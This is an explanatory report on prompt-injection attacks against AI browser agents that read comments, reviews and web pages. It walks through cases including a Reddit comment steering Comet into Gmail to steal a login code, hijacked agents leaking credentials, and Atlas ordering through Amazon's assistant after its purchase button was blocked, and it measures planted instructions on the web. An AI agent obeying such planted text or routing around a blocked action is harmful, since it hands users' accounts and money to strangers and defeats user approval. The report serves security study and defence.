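# AI agents that read hostile user-generated content while browsing and acting

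## Why is it risky for an AI agent to read what strangers write?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. A browser agent does this on the web by reading pages, clicking, typing and filling in forms, often in a browser where its user is already logged in to a mailbox, a few shops and a bank. OpenAI launched one in October 2025 as the agent mode of its ChatGPT Atlas browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that views pages and acts in the browser "just as you would".

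Much of what a browsing agent reads comes from neither its user nor the site's owner. Forum posts, comments, replies, product reviews and marketplace listings are user-generated content, meaning text or images that a site's visitors add to it. Anyone with an account can usually post some. A person can ignore a strange comment, but an agent is at risk because the model that reads the comment also decides what to click next.

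Suppose a user asks an agent to read a forum thread about headphones, look through the reviews in a few online shops, choose a pair under $100 and buy it. Plenty of people already use AI for the research. Before the Black Friday weekend of 2026, 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping, according to the National Retail Federation figure in NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026). Fewer people trust AI with the purchase. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. So an agent that also pays does more than most shoppers accept today.

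### What the agent does, step by step

Underneath, a browser agent is a fairly simple loop. Google sets it out in the developer documentation for Computer Use, a tool for building agents of this kind:

1. The developer's program sends the model the user's request, together with a screenshot of the current page and the settings for the tool.
2. The model proposes an action, such as a click at certain coordinates, and adds a short statement of its reason. A safety system may mark the action as allowed, as needing the user's approval, or as blocked.
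3. The program carries out the action in the browser. The model itself never touches the page.
4. The program takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model, which proposes the next action. The cycle repeats until the task ends.

Some agents receive text instead of the pictures this one receives. BrowserGym, a research framework for web agents, turns each page into an accessibility tree, the outline of headings, links and buttons that browsers prepare for screen readers. Every element gets an identifier, and the model answers with a command such as "click element 47". Converting a page to text carries its own risk because the text can include words that the page's styling hides from people, as Saxton (2026) found in *Hidden prompts in web content* using a test page about bin collections.

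Each turn of the loop adds material to the model's context, the running record it uses to choose its next action. On the headphones errand, the agent might open the thread, scroll through forty replies, visit three shops and read a page of reviews in each. By the time it reaches the checkout, its context holds one sentence from the user and perhaps several thousand words from people the user has never met. Google lists almost the same use, gathering prices and reviews from shops to inform a purchase, among the things developers can build. It also warns developers that the model may encounter untrusted content on the screen, and advises against using the tool where serious errors cannot be corrected.

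### One stream of text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words and fragments of words. Before each step, the agent's software combines text from several sources into one long input. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) lists the usual parts: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation with the user, descriptions of the available tools, and the output of every tool call so far, including web pages and product reviews. Developers label these parts, but the labels are just more tokens in the same sequence. Training teaches a model to give the labels weight, but no mechanism stops it from acting on a sentence from an untrusted source.

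Older software had a problem that looks similar, called SQL injection. Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. A careless programmer builds a command by pasting a visitor's input, such as a name, into the middle of prepared text. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the name early and add a new command, which the database then runs. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. Because the command's structure is already fixed, the database treats whatever fills the blank as a value. SQL injection still occurs where programmers don't use parameterised queries.

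In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a database treats data and instructions as different kinds of thing, whereas inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to rank instructions above text that merely looks like an instruction, or they can mark which passages are data. David C regards both as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology itself lacks. Rijo similarly describes the ranking learned in training as a preference that does not separate instructions from data.

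A strong preference still offers some protection, so not every hostile comment succeeds, even without a boundary. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini without any added defence. When pages contained deceptive pop-ups, the agent interacted with them in 64% to 100% of runs, depending on the type of pop-up. When the agent faced a different set of attacks, from the WASP benchmark, the attacker reached the goal in only one test out of 42. The same model's resistance therefore varied widely between attacks, and without a boundary nobody can guarantee that the next hostile comment will fail. OpenAI concedes this about its own browser agent, and expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully "solved".

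### How the problem got its name

Attacks that exploit this weakness are called prompt injection. The security company Preamble reported the flaw privately to OpenAI in May 2022, and a Twitter user asked about a "prompt-injection attack" the same month, but hardly anyone noticed. In September, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed publicly that a text submitted for translation could make GPT-3 ignore the translation task and write something else. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection. Willison, a software developer, hoped for a fix similar to parameterised queries, with instructions in one field and data in another. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already had a model with two such fields, and that text in the data field could still hijack it. By April 2023, Willison had concluded that this separation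 was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to implement on the models of the time.

Goodside demonstrated direct prompt injection, in which the attacker gives the text straight to the model. Within days, strangers got a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which replied automatically to any tweet mentioning remote work, to post threats against the US president. The bot could only post, so the damage was limited to embarrassment, but it was, in a small way, a program that read what anyone wrote and then acted under the startup's name. The next day, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

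*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) describes the form of prompt injection that matters for browser agents. In this attack, which the paper calls indirect prompt injection, the user is innocent and the attacker puts instructions in content the model will retrieve, such as a social media post. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's system.

Greshake and colleagues showed that their attacks worked on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they built on GPT-4. Bing Chat could run in a sidebar of the Edge browser and read whatever page the user had open, and instructions on the page affected it even when the user could not see them. The researchers also sorted the possible harms, from theft of personal data and fraud to slanted summaries. They noticed that an attacker might only need to state a goal, because the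 model would work out the steps.

These were researchers' demonstrations that an attack works, and most chatbots at the time could do little beyond talk. A manipulated chatbot could mislead its user, but the user still had to act. A browser agent can act itself. OpenAI lists things a hijacked agent could hypothetically do, such as forwarding a sensitive email, sending money and deleting files in the cloud.

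### Three ways to spoil the headphones errand

A *planted instruction* is text that someone puts into content in the hope that an AI system reading it will obey. Villa and Tan describe a case in which a user sends an agent to order the best-reviewed bow on a shopping site, and one review tells the agent to reply with the user's credit card details. If the agent complies, it is working for the reviewer instead of the user. Simple rules about actions do not help much, because the same command can be useful or harmful. A click may complete the purchase, post a reply or open an advertisement, depending only on the layout of the page.

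*Scam links* can work without changing the agent's task. Someone in the forum thread recommends a good pair of headphones and links to a fake shop that lists them for $59. The agent follows the link, finds that the headphones are within the budget and enters the card number. The reply gave the agent no orders, but it contained a lie that might also fool a hurried person.

*Manipulation without instructions* means biasing the agent's decision with false, selected or repeated content that contains no command. For example, a seller might buy thirty glowing reviews for a mediocre pair, or a handful of accounts might agree with one another in the thread. The agent then orders that pair from a real shop for $89. It arrives with a valid receipt, and the user may never find out that anything went wrong. Google recommends that agents ask for the user's approval before completing any purchase, which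 should stop some hijacked payments. In this case the user would approve the purchase because the product and price look plausible.

Villa and Tan exclude fake reviews from their proposed defence. They call them a moderation problem for platforms and suggest that the model's own reasoning is better suited to handling them. They are right that the problem is older than web agents, but previously a person read the reviews and could become suspicious of thirty similar ones. Hiding reviews from the agent would also defeat the task, since the user asked it to take them into account.

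Planted instructions and manipulation differ in method but can produce similar results. Rijo describes StakeBench, a benchmark from June 2026 whose makers ran 3,168 adversarial trials against two web agents. In one of the failures they identified, the shopper gets an acceptable recommendation but a competing seller loses the sale. The user would find it hard to distinguish this from the effect of a few fake reviews.

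### Why a comment differs from a malicious website

Attackers can also build their own sites. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found some with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The attacker controls all of such a site's content but must first lure the agent there, perhaps by raising the site's search ranking. A browser restricted to a list of approved domains won't load it.

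An attacker who posts a comment doesn't have to build a website or lure anyone to it. The page already has readers, and it is on a domain that the user trusts and may have named in the request. A filter that checks addresses lets the agent through because the forum is well known. Brave, which makes a rival browser, demonstrated that a Reddit comment could hijack Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Brave has since warned that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to such attacks, according to Fortune (2025).

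An attacker who posts a comment controls only one box on the page. They cannot move the checkout button, and a moderator may delete the comment. But if an agent follows instructions in the comment, the attacker can use the site's own features through the user's logged-in account, including replies, direct messages and settings. Villa and Tan call this Cross-Site Prompting, after cross-site scripting, an old attack in which a stranger's post carries program code that runs in other visitors' browsers. Websites now strip code out of posts, but a planted instruction is harder to filter out because it is written in ordinary language, like the text around it.

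Such boxes are common. Villa and Tan used language models to label 5,664 real pages and counted 90,408 pieces of content that came from users, outside sellers or embedded third parties such as advertisers. Pages averaged about nine pieces each in a general sample of popular sites and about 23 in a sample of recorded browsing tasks, which has the kind of pages an agent would see while doing a task.

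An agent can encounter hostile text even on an honest owner's site, because strangers can post there. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) count as untrusted anything on a page that its owner cannot vouch for, including reviews and comments on respectable sites. They assume that the owner means well, partly because a malicious page can do harm simply by loading, and partly because half of all internet traffic goes to some 3,000 domains, most of them run by organisations with a reputation to lose. This assumption is sensible, but it only lets an agent trust what the owner controls, such as a shop's menus and buttons, and the reviews remain untrusted.

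Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into using its authority by someone who lacks that authority. A reviewer who cannot spend the user's money can try to trick the agent into spending it. David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the agent from buying the headphones once it had read the first review, because a stranger on a forum has no right to pay with the user's card. But the user asked for the reading and the paying in the same request, so designers who want to allow both have to divide the work, for instance by letting one model read the reviews and another one act.

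## How have comments and web pages hijacked browser agents?

In September 2022, strangers hijacked a Twitter bot belonging to Remoteli.io, a site that collects remote job openings. They got it to repeat embarrassing and ridiculous phrases, according to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022).

The bot used OpenAI's GPT-3 model. The Decoder reported that it also spread false news, and that someone got it to post its own instructions, which told it to be positive about remote work and to write as "we". Strangers did all this to a live account, so it was a real incident, not a proof of concept, though the only victim was the startup.

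### A Reddit comment and a Gmail inbox

Three years later, agents could do much more than post. The AI search company Perplexity released the Comet browser in July 2025, and outside researchers soon found vulnerabilities in it. OODA Loop's *Perplexity’s AI-powered Comet browser has a vulnerability* reports that a team at Guardio ran scam tests and a team at Brave examined whether text on a page could take over the assistant.

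Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* describes Brave's demonstration, in which a user opened a Reddit post and clicked Comet's button to summarise the page. One comment contained planted instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text on Reddit until a reader clicks it. A person scrolling past would not have seen the instructions, but Comet sent them to its model along with the rest of the page.

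The user did nothing more after the first click. The agent left Reddit, read the user's email address from their Perplexity account page, and started a new login, which made Perplexity email a one-time code. It then opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code. Finally, it posted the address and the code as a reply to the original comment, where the attacker could collect them and take over the Perplexity account.

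The user had asked Comet to summarize one page, which requires neither access to email nor the ability to post. Comet had both because it could use everything the user's browser could reach. It posted the stolen code in a Reddit reply, so the attacker did not need a server to receive it.

The same-origin policy, a long-standing browser defence, stops code on one site from reading data that belongs to another, so a script on Reddit cannot read a user's Gmail. In Brave's demonstration, the agent opened Gmail the way its user would, so neither the policy nor Gmail blocked it. Chaikin and Sahib call such protections "effectively useless" against this kind of attack.

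They also warn that the same access could extend to banks, company systems and cloud storage. Their proof of concept went no further than one Perplexity account, and many banks log customers out after a few idle minutes. But an intruder in an email inbox could still get into other accounts, because many services send login codes and password resets there.

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and put a first fix in place, but Brave retested it the next day and found the fix incomplete. Another test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, and Brave published on 20 August. Further testing after publication showed that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack, so Brave added a correction and reported the problem again.

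Perplexity's head of communications gave the press a different account, saying "This vulnerability is fixed" and that the company had worked with Brave on the repair, according to PPC Land. Brave's correction is more credible because it rests on a retest, although Brave had a commercial interest, as it was building its own browsing agent, Leo. Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, mentioned the rivalry and accepted the finding. He doubted Brave's first suggested remedy, that browsers should separate the user's instructions from the page before sending both to the model. "If only it were that easy!" he wrote, because the model receives both as one stream of tokens. He suspected that the whole concept of an agentic browser extension "is fatally flawed and cannot be built safely", which would apply to Leo as well.

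Perplexity also had an earlier warning. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an audit by the security company Trail of Bits before Comet's launch. In one test, planted instructions led the agent through two web pages into Gmail, and the agent sent the contents of the inbox to an address the testers controlled. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Brave still reached Gmail in the month of the launch, possibly through different gaps.

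### Text in a screenshot, and a page the user only opened

The Reddit comment was ordinary page text, which a filter could at least scan. In October 2025, Brave published a second set of findings that made filtering look harder. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib showed that Comet treated text in a screenshot as commands even when the text was too faint for a person to notice. They suspected that text-recognition software passed the words to the model, but could not be sure because Comet's code is not public.

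In that demonstration the user had to take the screenshot, but an agent that works from screenshots, as Google's Computer Use tool does, takes one at every step. The posts, listings and reviews it reads often include pictures that visitors uploaded.

The other October finding concerned Fellou, a smaller AI browser. Fellou showed some resistance to hidden instructions but treated visible page text as trusted. When a user told the assistant to go to a website, Fellou sent the site's content to its model, even if the user hadn't asked for a summary or posed a question about the page. That content could override what the user wanted. A user could have read the planted instruction on screen, but the model would already have received it.

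Both findings are proofs of concept. Chaikin and Sahib say that the agents went on to misuse their browser tools but, unlike in the Reddit case, they don't list accounts or data. The October work therefore adds new attack routes more than new kinds of damage. Brave notified Fellou on 20 August and Perplexity on 1 October, then published on 21 October. Its timeline lists no reply or fix from either company. Fellou had two months to respond, while Perplexity had less than three weeks, which is short for a flaw of this kind.

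Brave concluded that agentic browsing would stay "inherently dangerous" until the whole category of browsers improved. Sahib, in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, says that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas that October. According to Fortune, Atlas's safeguards include a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and Watch Mode, which is meant to keep the user paying attention while the agent is on a sensitive site.

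### Six products, one puzzle

In June 2026, the security company LayerX published a trick it had tested on six products: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. LayerX called the trick BioShocking, after a video game whose main character is brainwashed into believing in a false reality.

In an attack described by LayerX, users asked six browser agents to solve a puzzle on a web page. The attacker controlled the whole page, not just a comment on an honest site. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, and the agents learned to give them. Its last step sent them to a page on the code-hosting site GitHub, in a repository that stood in for the one at the user's workplace. All six agents copied login credentials from there and handed them over. None recognised that their safety rules forbade this, and LayerX shows one celebrating its win.

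On the researchers' own page, the "hidden code" in the puzzle was a plain text file in a controlled test environment, and nobody lost a password. The coverage made this sound a little worse, with Horne (2026) writing in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* that the code was really sensitive data such as saved passwords or session cookies. The agents still treated a request for credentials as part of a game, and a real attacker could have pointed them at any site where the user was logged in.

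LayerX argues that the game defeated the safety training because an agent that treats a task as a game applies the game's rules to whatever it does. That is plausible, but LayerX did not test the agents on the same final request without the puzzle, and some of them might have copied the file anyway. The six results are also single demonstrations with no attack success rate, so they cannot show whether one product resisted better than another.

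LayerX gave the vendors plenty of time to respond, reporting the problem to five of them in October 2025 and to Anthropic in January 2026. It lists only OpenAI's Atlas as fixed. It says that Perplexity closed the report without acting, that Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never replied, and that Anthropic's status is "Patch failed". *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) repeats this list and notes that the outlet had contacted the vendors individually. The list is LayerX's own account, so the evidence that Atlas was fixed comes from the attackers, which makes it better than a vendor's statement.

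### A comment on X that ended at an Amazon checkout

OpenAI's fix dealt with that puzzle, but strangers' comments could still hijack Atlas, as the security company Zenity showed at the Black Hat conference on 5 August 2026. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes one demonstration, in which a user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A stranger's comment under the post led Atlas to a page that the attacker controlled. Atlas then went to WhatsApp Web, read the user's contact list and sent every contact a phishing message.

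In a second demonstration, the agent went to Amazon, put items in the victim's cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI had restricted Atlas from clicking the final purchase button, and the restriction held, but the agent then asked Rufus, Amazon's AI shopping assistant, to place the order. This attack closely resembles the headphones errand, which also begins with a public thread and ends with a purchase.

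Zenity reported these attacks to OpenAI in January 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the report, but the flaws were still open in August. According to SecurityWeek, there is no easy patch because the browser is designed to read pages and act on them across logged-in sites. Logged-out mode should have prevented both outcomes, since the agent would have had no access to a contact list or stored card, but it would also have made the agent useless for many of the errands people want it to do. OpenAI shut Atlas down on 9 August, four days after the presentation, according to Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI Closes Atlas Browser* (2026), so there will be no later version to retest.

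Zenity also attacked four other products, and its work on Comet most clearly documents what happened after a fix. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes a calendar invitation with hidden instructions. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent read private files on the user's computer. The same method let the attacker take over the user's entire password manager account and lock the user out. Perplexity responded with a hard rule, enforced outside the model, that blocked the agent from opening local files. Zenity bypassed the rule twice and reported it both times. It complains that each fix blocked only the exact method it had disclosed and left the agent just as likely to follow strangers' instructions.

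Some of the more dramatic results matter mainly to programmers and their employers, because the attacks rely on developer tools, such as database consoles, that most people don't run at home. Zenity says it used such tools on the user's own computer to gain full control of a machine through Comet and to corrupt a database through Microsoft's Edge. Google and Microsoft had tried to keep their agents away from these tools, but Zenity bypassed those blocks.

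These attacks were all proofs of concept, and PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* notes that the research did not confirm widespread exploitation. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has a reason to present the problem as large. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reported that the company announced $125 million in new funding that same week. Its co-founder Michael Bargury said, "This is not a bug we can patch away", but some vendors did issue fixes. Others replied that the behaviour was intended.

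### Claude for Chrome and the approval box

An obvious safeguard against all these attacks is to make the agent ask the user before acting. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, an extension that adds an agent to Google's browser, does this by default, but users can switch to a mode called "Act without asking". Two findings published in the summer of 2026 differ on how much the approval step helps.

Zenity reported an attack that began when a user asked Claude to summarise their latest emails, one of which contained instructions planted where the user could not see them. The agent gave the attacker the contents of the Gmail inbox, shared the user's entire Google Drive, and helped the attacker take over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts. According to Zenity, the attack worked even in the mode that asks before acting. Anthropic received the reports in December 2025 and January 2026 and classified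 them as "informative", a label for reports that it does not treat as flaws to fix. SecurityWeek lists the findings as unpatched.

The other finding, from July, came from Manifold Security, another security company. It found that a second extension in the same browser could start Claude's tasks by faking a click from the user, without a comment, an email or any other planted text. Claude's extension never checked whether a real person had clicked. According to The Hacker News (2026), the rogue extension cannot give Claude its own instructions. It can only choose from nine tasks that Anthropic built in, but these include reading the user's Gmail, the latest Google Doc with its comments, and the calendar.

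Under the default setting, the forged click loads the task, but the user still has to approve it before Claude reads anything. In "Act without asking" mode, the task runs silently. Manifold scored the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode. An extension needs permission to run code on Anthropic's claude.ai site to forge the click, so Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, overstated the risk by writing that "any browser extension you install" could do this. However, many people never check which of their extensions have that permission.

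Manifold also reported that the extension's side panel could start with all approvals switched off. Only the extension itself could trigger this, so an outsider could exploit it only through another flaw that exposed the setting.

Manifold sent both reports to Anthropic on 21 May 2026. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and then closed them. It said that the forged click was already covered by an earlier report, which "remains open pending a complete fix". It called the second report informative, on the grounds that the extension turns approvals off only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. Yet Anthropic's internal report on the first problem had been marked as resolved before 9 June. On 7 July Manifold checked version 1.0.80, eight releases after the one it first tested, and found the relevant code unchanged. TechRadar also reported the eight releases without a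 change. The Hacker News downloaded the extension, checked the code itself and found both weaknesses still there. As of 14 July there was no patch.

The earlier report concerned ClaudeBleed, a flaw LayerX had found in April. It let another extension, even one with no special permissions, give Claude any instruction. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to the nine tasks. This was a real improvement, because triggering a task such as reading a calendar gives an attacker much less power than writing Claude's instructions, but the fix didn't verify who was clicking.

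Some months earlier, visiting a web page was enough to expose the extension to attack. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that researchers at Koi Security had found a flaw, which they named ShadowPrompt, that let any website send Claude prompts as though the user had typed them. It came from two ordinary programming mistakes, one of them in a third-party component. BeyondMachines gives version 1.0.41, released on 15 January 2026, as the first safe one, so Anthropic had fixed the flaw before it became public.

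Flaws like these differ from the Reddit comment, even when the damage looks alike. The forged click works the same way whichever Claude model the user selects, because the mistake is in the software around the model, where programmers can find and correct it. The same is true of BragJack, a proof of concept from September 2026 in which one malicious extension took control of the AI assistants in five browser products, including Claude's. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, reports that Google and Microsoft have patched their browsers. Even with such mistakes corrected, the software would still pass strangers' comments to a model that may obey them.

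### A real theft, without a browser

On 4 May 2026 someone used a public post to steal a large sum from a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok, the AI model that answers users on X, though the victim was not the user of a browser agent. Bankrbot, a payment bot that carries out transfers when people write commands to it on X, had automatically created the wallet for Grok's account. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft from posts on X, since the attacker's own message has been deleted.

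The attacker posted a message in Morse code and tagged Grok, which translated it and published the result in a reply. The translation was an instruction to Bankrbot to send tokens to the attacker, and Bankrbot sent them. Tokens worth about $155,000 to $200,000 left the wallet. A Bankrbot developer later said that 80% had been returned and that the rest was still under discussion.

OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports a similar loss, and the AI Incident Database also lists the case. Bankrbot's makers had foreseen the danger, so an earlier version of the bot ignored replies from Grok, but they lost this block when they rewrote the software. They have since added a stronger one. A spending limit or a list of approved recipients would probably have reduced the loss or prevented the theft, whatever Grok had written.

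Attacks on browser agents are much less well documented. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a large theft from a browser agent's user that began with a comment, a review or a post. Smaller thefts may have gone unrecognized, since a victim who finds a strange order on their Amazon account can't easily trace it to a comment their agent read a week earlier.

### Which conditions recur

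The table leaves out Brave's October findings, for which the published account does not list the accounts the agent reached.

| Case | Where the attack came from | What the agent could use | Approval step | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remoteli.io bot, 2022 | Public tweets | Its own Twitter account | None | Real, embarrassment only |
| Comet, 2025 | Reddit comment | Perplexity, Gmail and Reddit accounts | None | Proof of concept |
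| Six products, 2026 | Attacker's web page | GitHub repository | None | Proof of concept |
| Atlas, 2026 | Comment on X | WhatsApp and Amazon accounts | Purchase button blocked, but the agent found another way | Proof of concept |
| Claude for Chrome, 2026 | Email | Gmail, Google Drive, Slack, X and Claude accounts | Present, did not stop the attack | Proof of concept |
| Claude for Chrome, 2026 | Another extension | Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar | Present by default, stops the task unless the user approves | Proof of concept |
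| Bankrbot, 2026 | Public post on X | Cryptocurrency wallet | None | Real theft |

The only condition common to every row is that the agent already had permission to use something valuable, usually through a login the user had left active. No attacker had to guess a password to get started, and those who obtained passwords or codes did so afterwards, using the agent's existing access.

Closing the email tab before asking for a summary would not have helped in Brave's demonstration, because the agent opened Gmail by itself and used the stored login. The browser agents did need to be able to move from the page they were reading to another site. The Twitter bot never left Twitter, and it could embarrass its owner but not steal from anyone.

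Many of the hijacked agents, but not all, lacked an approval step. An approval step would have interrupted the Reddit attack, which depended on the user noticing nothing. On Claude for Chrome, the approval step stopped a forged click but not an attack by email. Approval also depends on the user's judgment, and someone who has asked for a summary of their inbox expects the agent to open Gmail and will probably say yes when it asks.

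In every browser case where the user made a request, the request was harmless, such as summarising a page, accepting a meeting or signing up for a newsletter. Avoiding risky tasks would therefore not have made the user safer. These cases are also all successful attacks that researchers chose to publish. Failed attempts are seldom written up, so the cases show how far a hijacked agent can go but not how often a planted comment succeeds.

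## How common are planted instructions on the real web, and do they work?

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for planted instructions. Across those addresses and two other sources, it confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages. In the 1.2 billion addresses alone, 9,676 pages contained at least one, or about one page in 124,000.

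### A search of 1.2 billion pages

Most of the material came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a program collects by following links. The researchers processed about half of its October 2025 edition. They added results from Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for connected machines and so can find servers that no page links to.

The researchers searched more than a billion pages for telltale phrases, because running a detection model over that many would have taken too much computing power. They gathered the phrases from research papers, industry reports and known attacks, then expanded the list to 3,963 entries by swapping in synonyms.

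The search produced 31,206 matches, about half of which were false alarms. Tutorials and news stories about prompt injection contain the same phrases as attacks. The researchers therefore examined up to 1,000 characters of context for each match, grouped matches with the same wording and position, and judged the groups by hand, opening representative pages in a browser. They counted a match only if it served as an instruction to an AI system, not if it quoted or explained one. They automatically counted any match in an HTTP header, a block of technical information that a server sends ahead of each page and that browsers don't display, because such a phrase has no ordinary reason to be there.

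This makes the count a believable minimum, but nobody knows how much higher the true number is. The search could not find instructions inside pictures, and it may have missed ones in other languages or with unfamiliar wording. A site can also show planted text only to AI agents and give everyone else, including the archive's crawler, a clean page.

But most of the 15,387 instructions are copies, so far fewer people wrote them. Khodayari and colleagues grouped sentences that differ only in a detail, such as a number or a topic, into 363 templates, and 54 of these account for 95% of cases. The most common, with 3,504 copies, is a request for random numbers in place of whatever the AI was doing. Four of the ten most common templates each appear on only one host, which is roughly one website. Another appears on 1,018 hosts, half of the total, and almost always once per host, so it seems more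 likely to come from a setting in shared server software than from a thousand separate decisions.

### What the planted text asks for

The researchers grouped the instructions by meaning and labelled each group by its apparent purpose. Some instructions have more than one purpose, so the table's rows add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Planted instructions | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
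| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce nonsense or endless text |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't reuse personal or copyrighted material |
| Bot detection | 3,096 | 245 | Reveal that an AI is reading or filling in the page |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Abandon the current task |
| Reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise or cite a product, person or website |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system's own instructions or other secrets |

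Many of the people who plant instructions are defending their websites against AI companies that copy them in bulk. They want to stop, break or detect the copying programs. Employers similarly plant text in application forms to catch applicants who let an AI fill them in. Khodayari and colleagues concluded that the main targets are crawlers and scrapers, which collect pages in large numbers, followed by AI search tools. An agent running an errand for one user may read the same text, but it probably wasn't the intended target.

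Data theft is rare here, though it is the goal of many published attacks on browser agents. Of the 13 cases, nine target the AI system's own instructions and only four target secrets such as credentials.

The reputation category matters most to someone shopping for headphones. It includes 1,040 instructions that promote content or products and 502 that demand a positive review. Planted instructions are rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure sites, but shopping and job-listing sites have higher-than-usual rates even near the top of the popularity ranking. Banking and air travel sites have low rates.

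### Who planted it

Site operators planted 80.6% of the instructions in the Common Crawl data. People who post content such as job ads and marketplace listings on platforms planted 17.6%. Visitors planted the remaining 1.8% in comments and similar contributions, a total of 220 instructions on 127 pages.

Comments, job posts and listings together make up 19.4% of the instructions, but this share understates how active strangers are. An operator can put an instruction on thousands of pages by adding one line to a site's design, whereas a commenter has to post each comment separately. Counting hosts corrects for this. Operators were responsible for the instructions on 179 hosts, platform contributors on 25 and commenters on 81, so comments make up 1.8% of the instructions but account for 28% of the affected hosts.

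The share of instructions written by strangers is probably higher still for a browser agent. More than half of the operators' instructions (5,408) are in HTTP headers, which an agent that works from screenshots or an accessibility tree never receives. If those are excluded, strangers wrote about 35% of all the instructions.

Contributors often have an obvious motive to plant instructions. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes a tool for finding hidden instructions in documents. It found them in numerous CVs, almost all asking the AI to recommend hiring the candidate or something similar. It also found hidden text in students' theses and in academic papers, where the text was apparently meant to win a good review from any AI that helped with peer review. People who hide such text gain only if an AI makes or influences a decision about them, and they know which decision it will be. A seller writing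 a marketplace listing is in the same position.

These findings don't show how common planted instructions are on social media. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that disallow crawlers, so it misses most of Facebook, LinkedIn and X, which a browser agent can read if its user is logged in. The 220 cases therefore come mainly from the open web, such as blogs and public forums. They also can't be converted into a rate per comment, because the study counted pages and hosts, and one page may hold a single comment or several hundred.

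In April 2026, Google acknowledged that people had already observed prompt injections on social media and announced a separate study of them. That study does not appear to have come out as of early December 2026. In *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Keane (2026) classified about 10% of 137,014 items on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents do the posting, as injections, though a single agent skewed the results. That figure is not a reliable estimate for social networks where people post.

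### Do models obey what is already out there?

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the planted instructions they had found would work. They drew 100 different instructions at random, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Every model received every page in four formats, making 5,200 trials. The researchers then read each answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of summarising the page.

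| Format | Followed the instruction | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, the code that describes the page | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot, a structured outline of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including the HTTP header | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The models complied with the planted instructions in 81 trials, or 1.6%. Small models given plain text had the highest rate, at 8.0%, while the other groups complied on 2.4% to 3.4% of plain-text pages. The closed-source models, which include OpenAI's GPT, complied in 5 of their 800 trials across all formats.

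The format affects whether the model can recognize a planted instruction. Most are placed where people can't see them. In the HTML or a snapshot, the model can often tell that a sentence is hidden or doesn't belong to the article. Reducing the page to plain text removes those clues, so the instruction reads like any other sentence.

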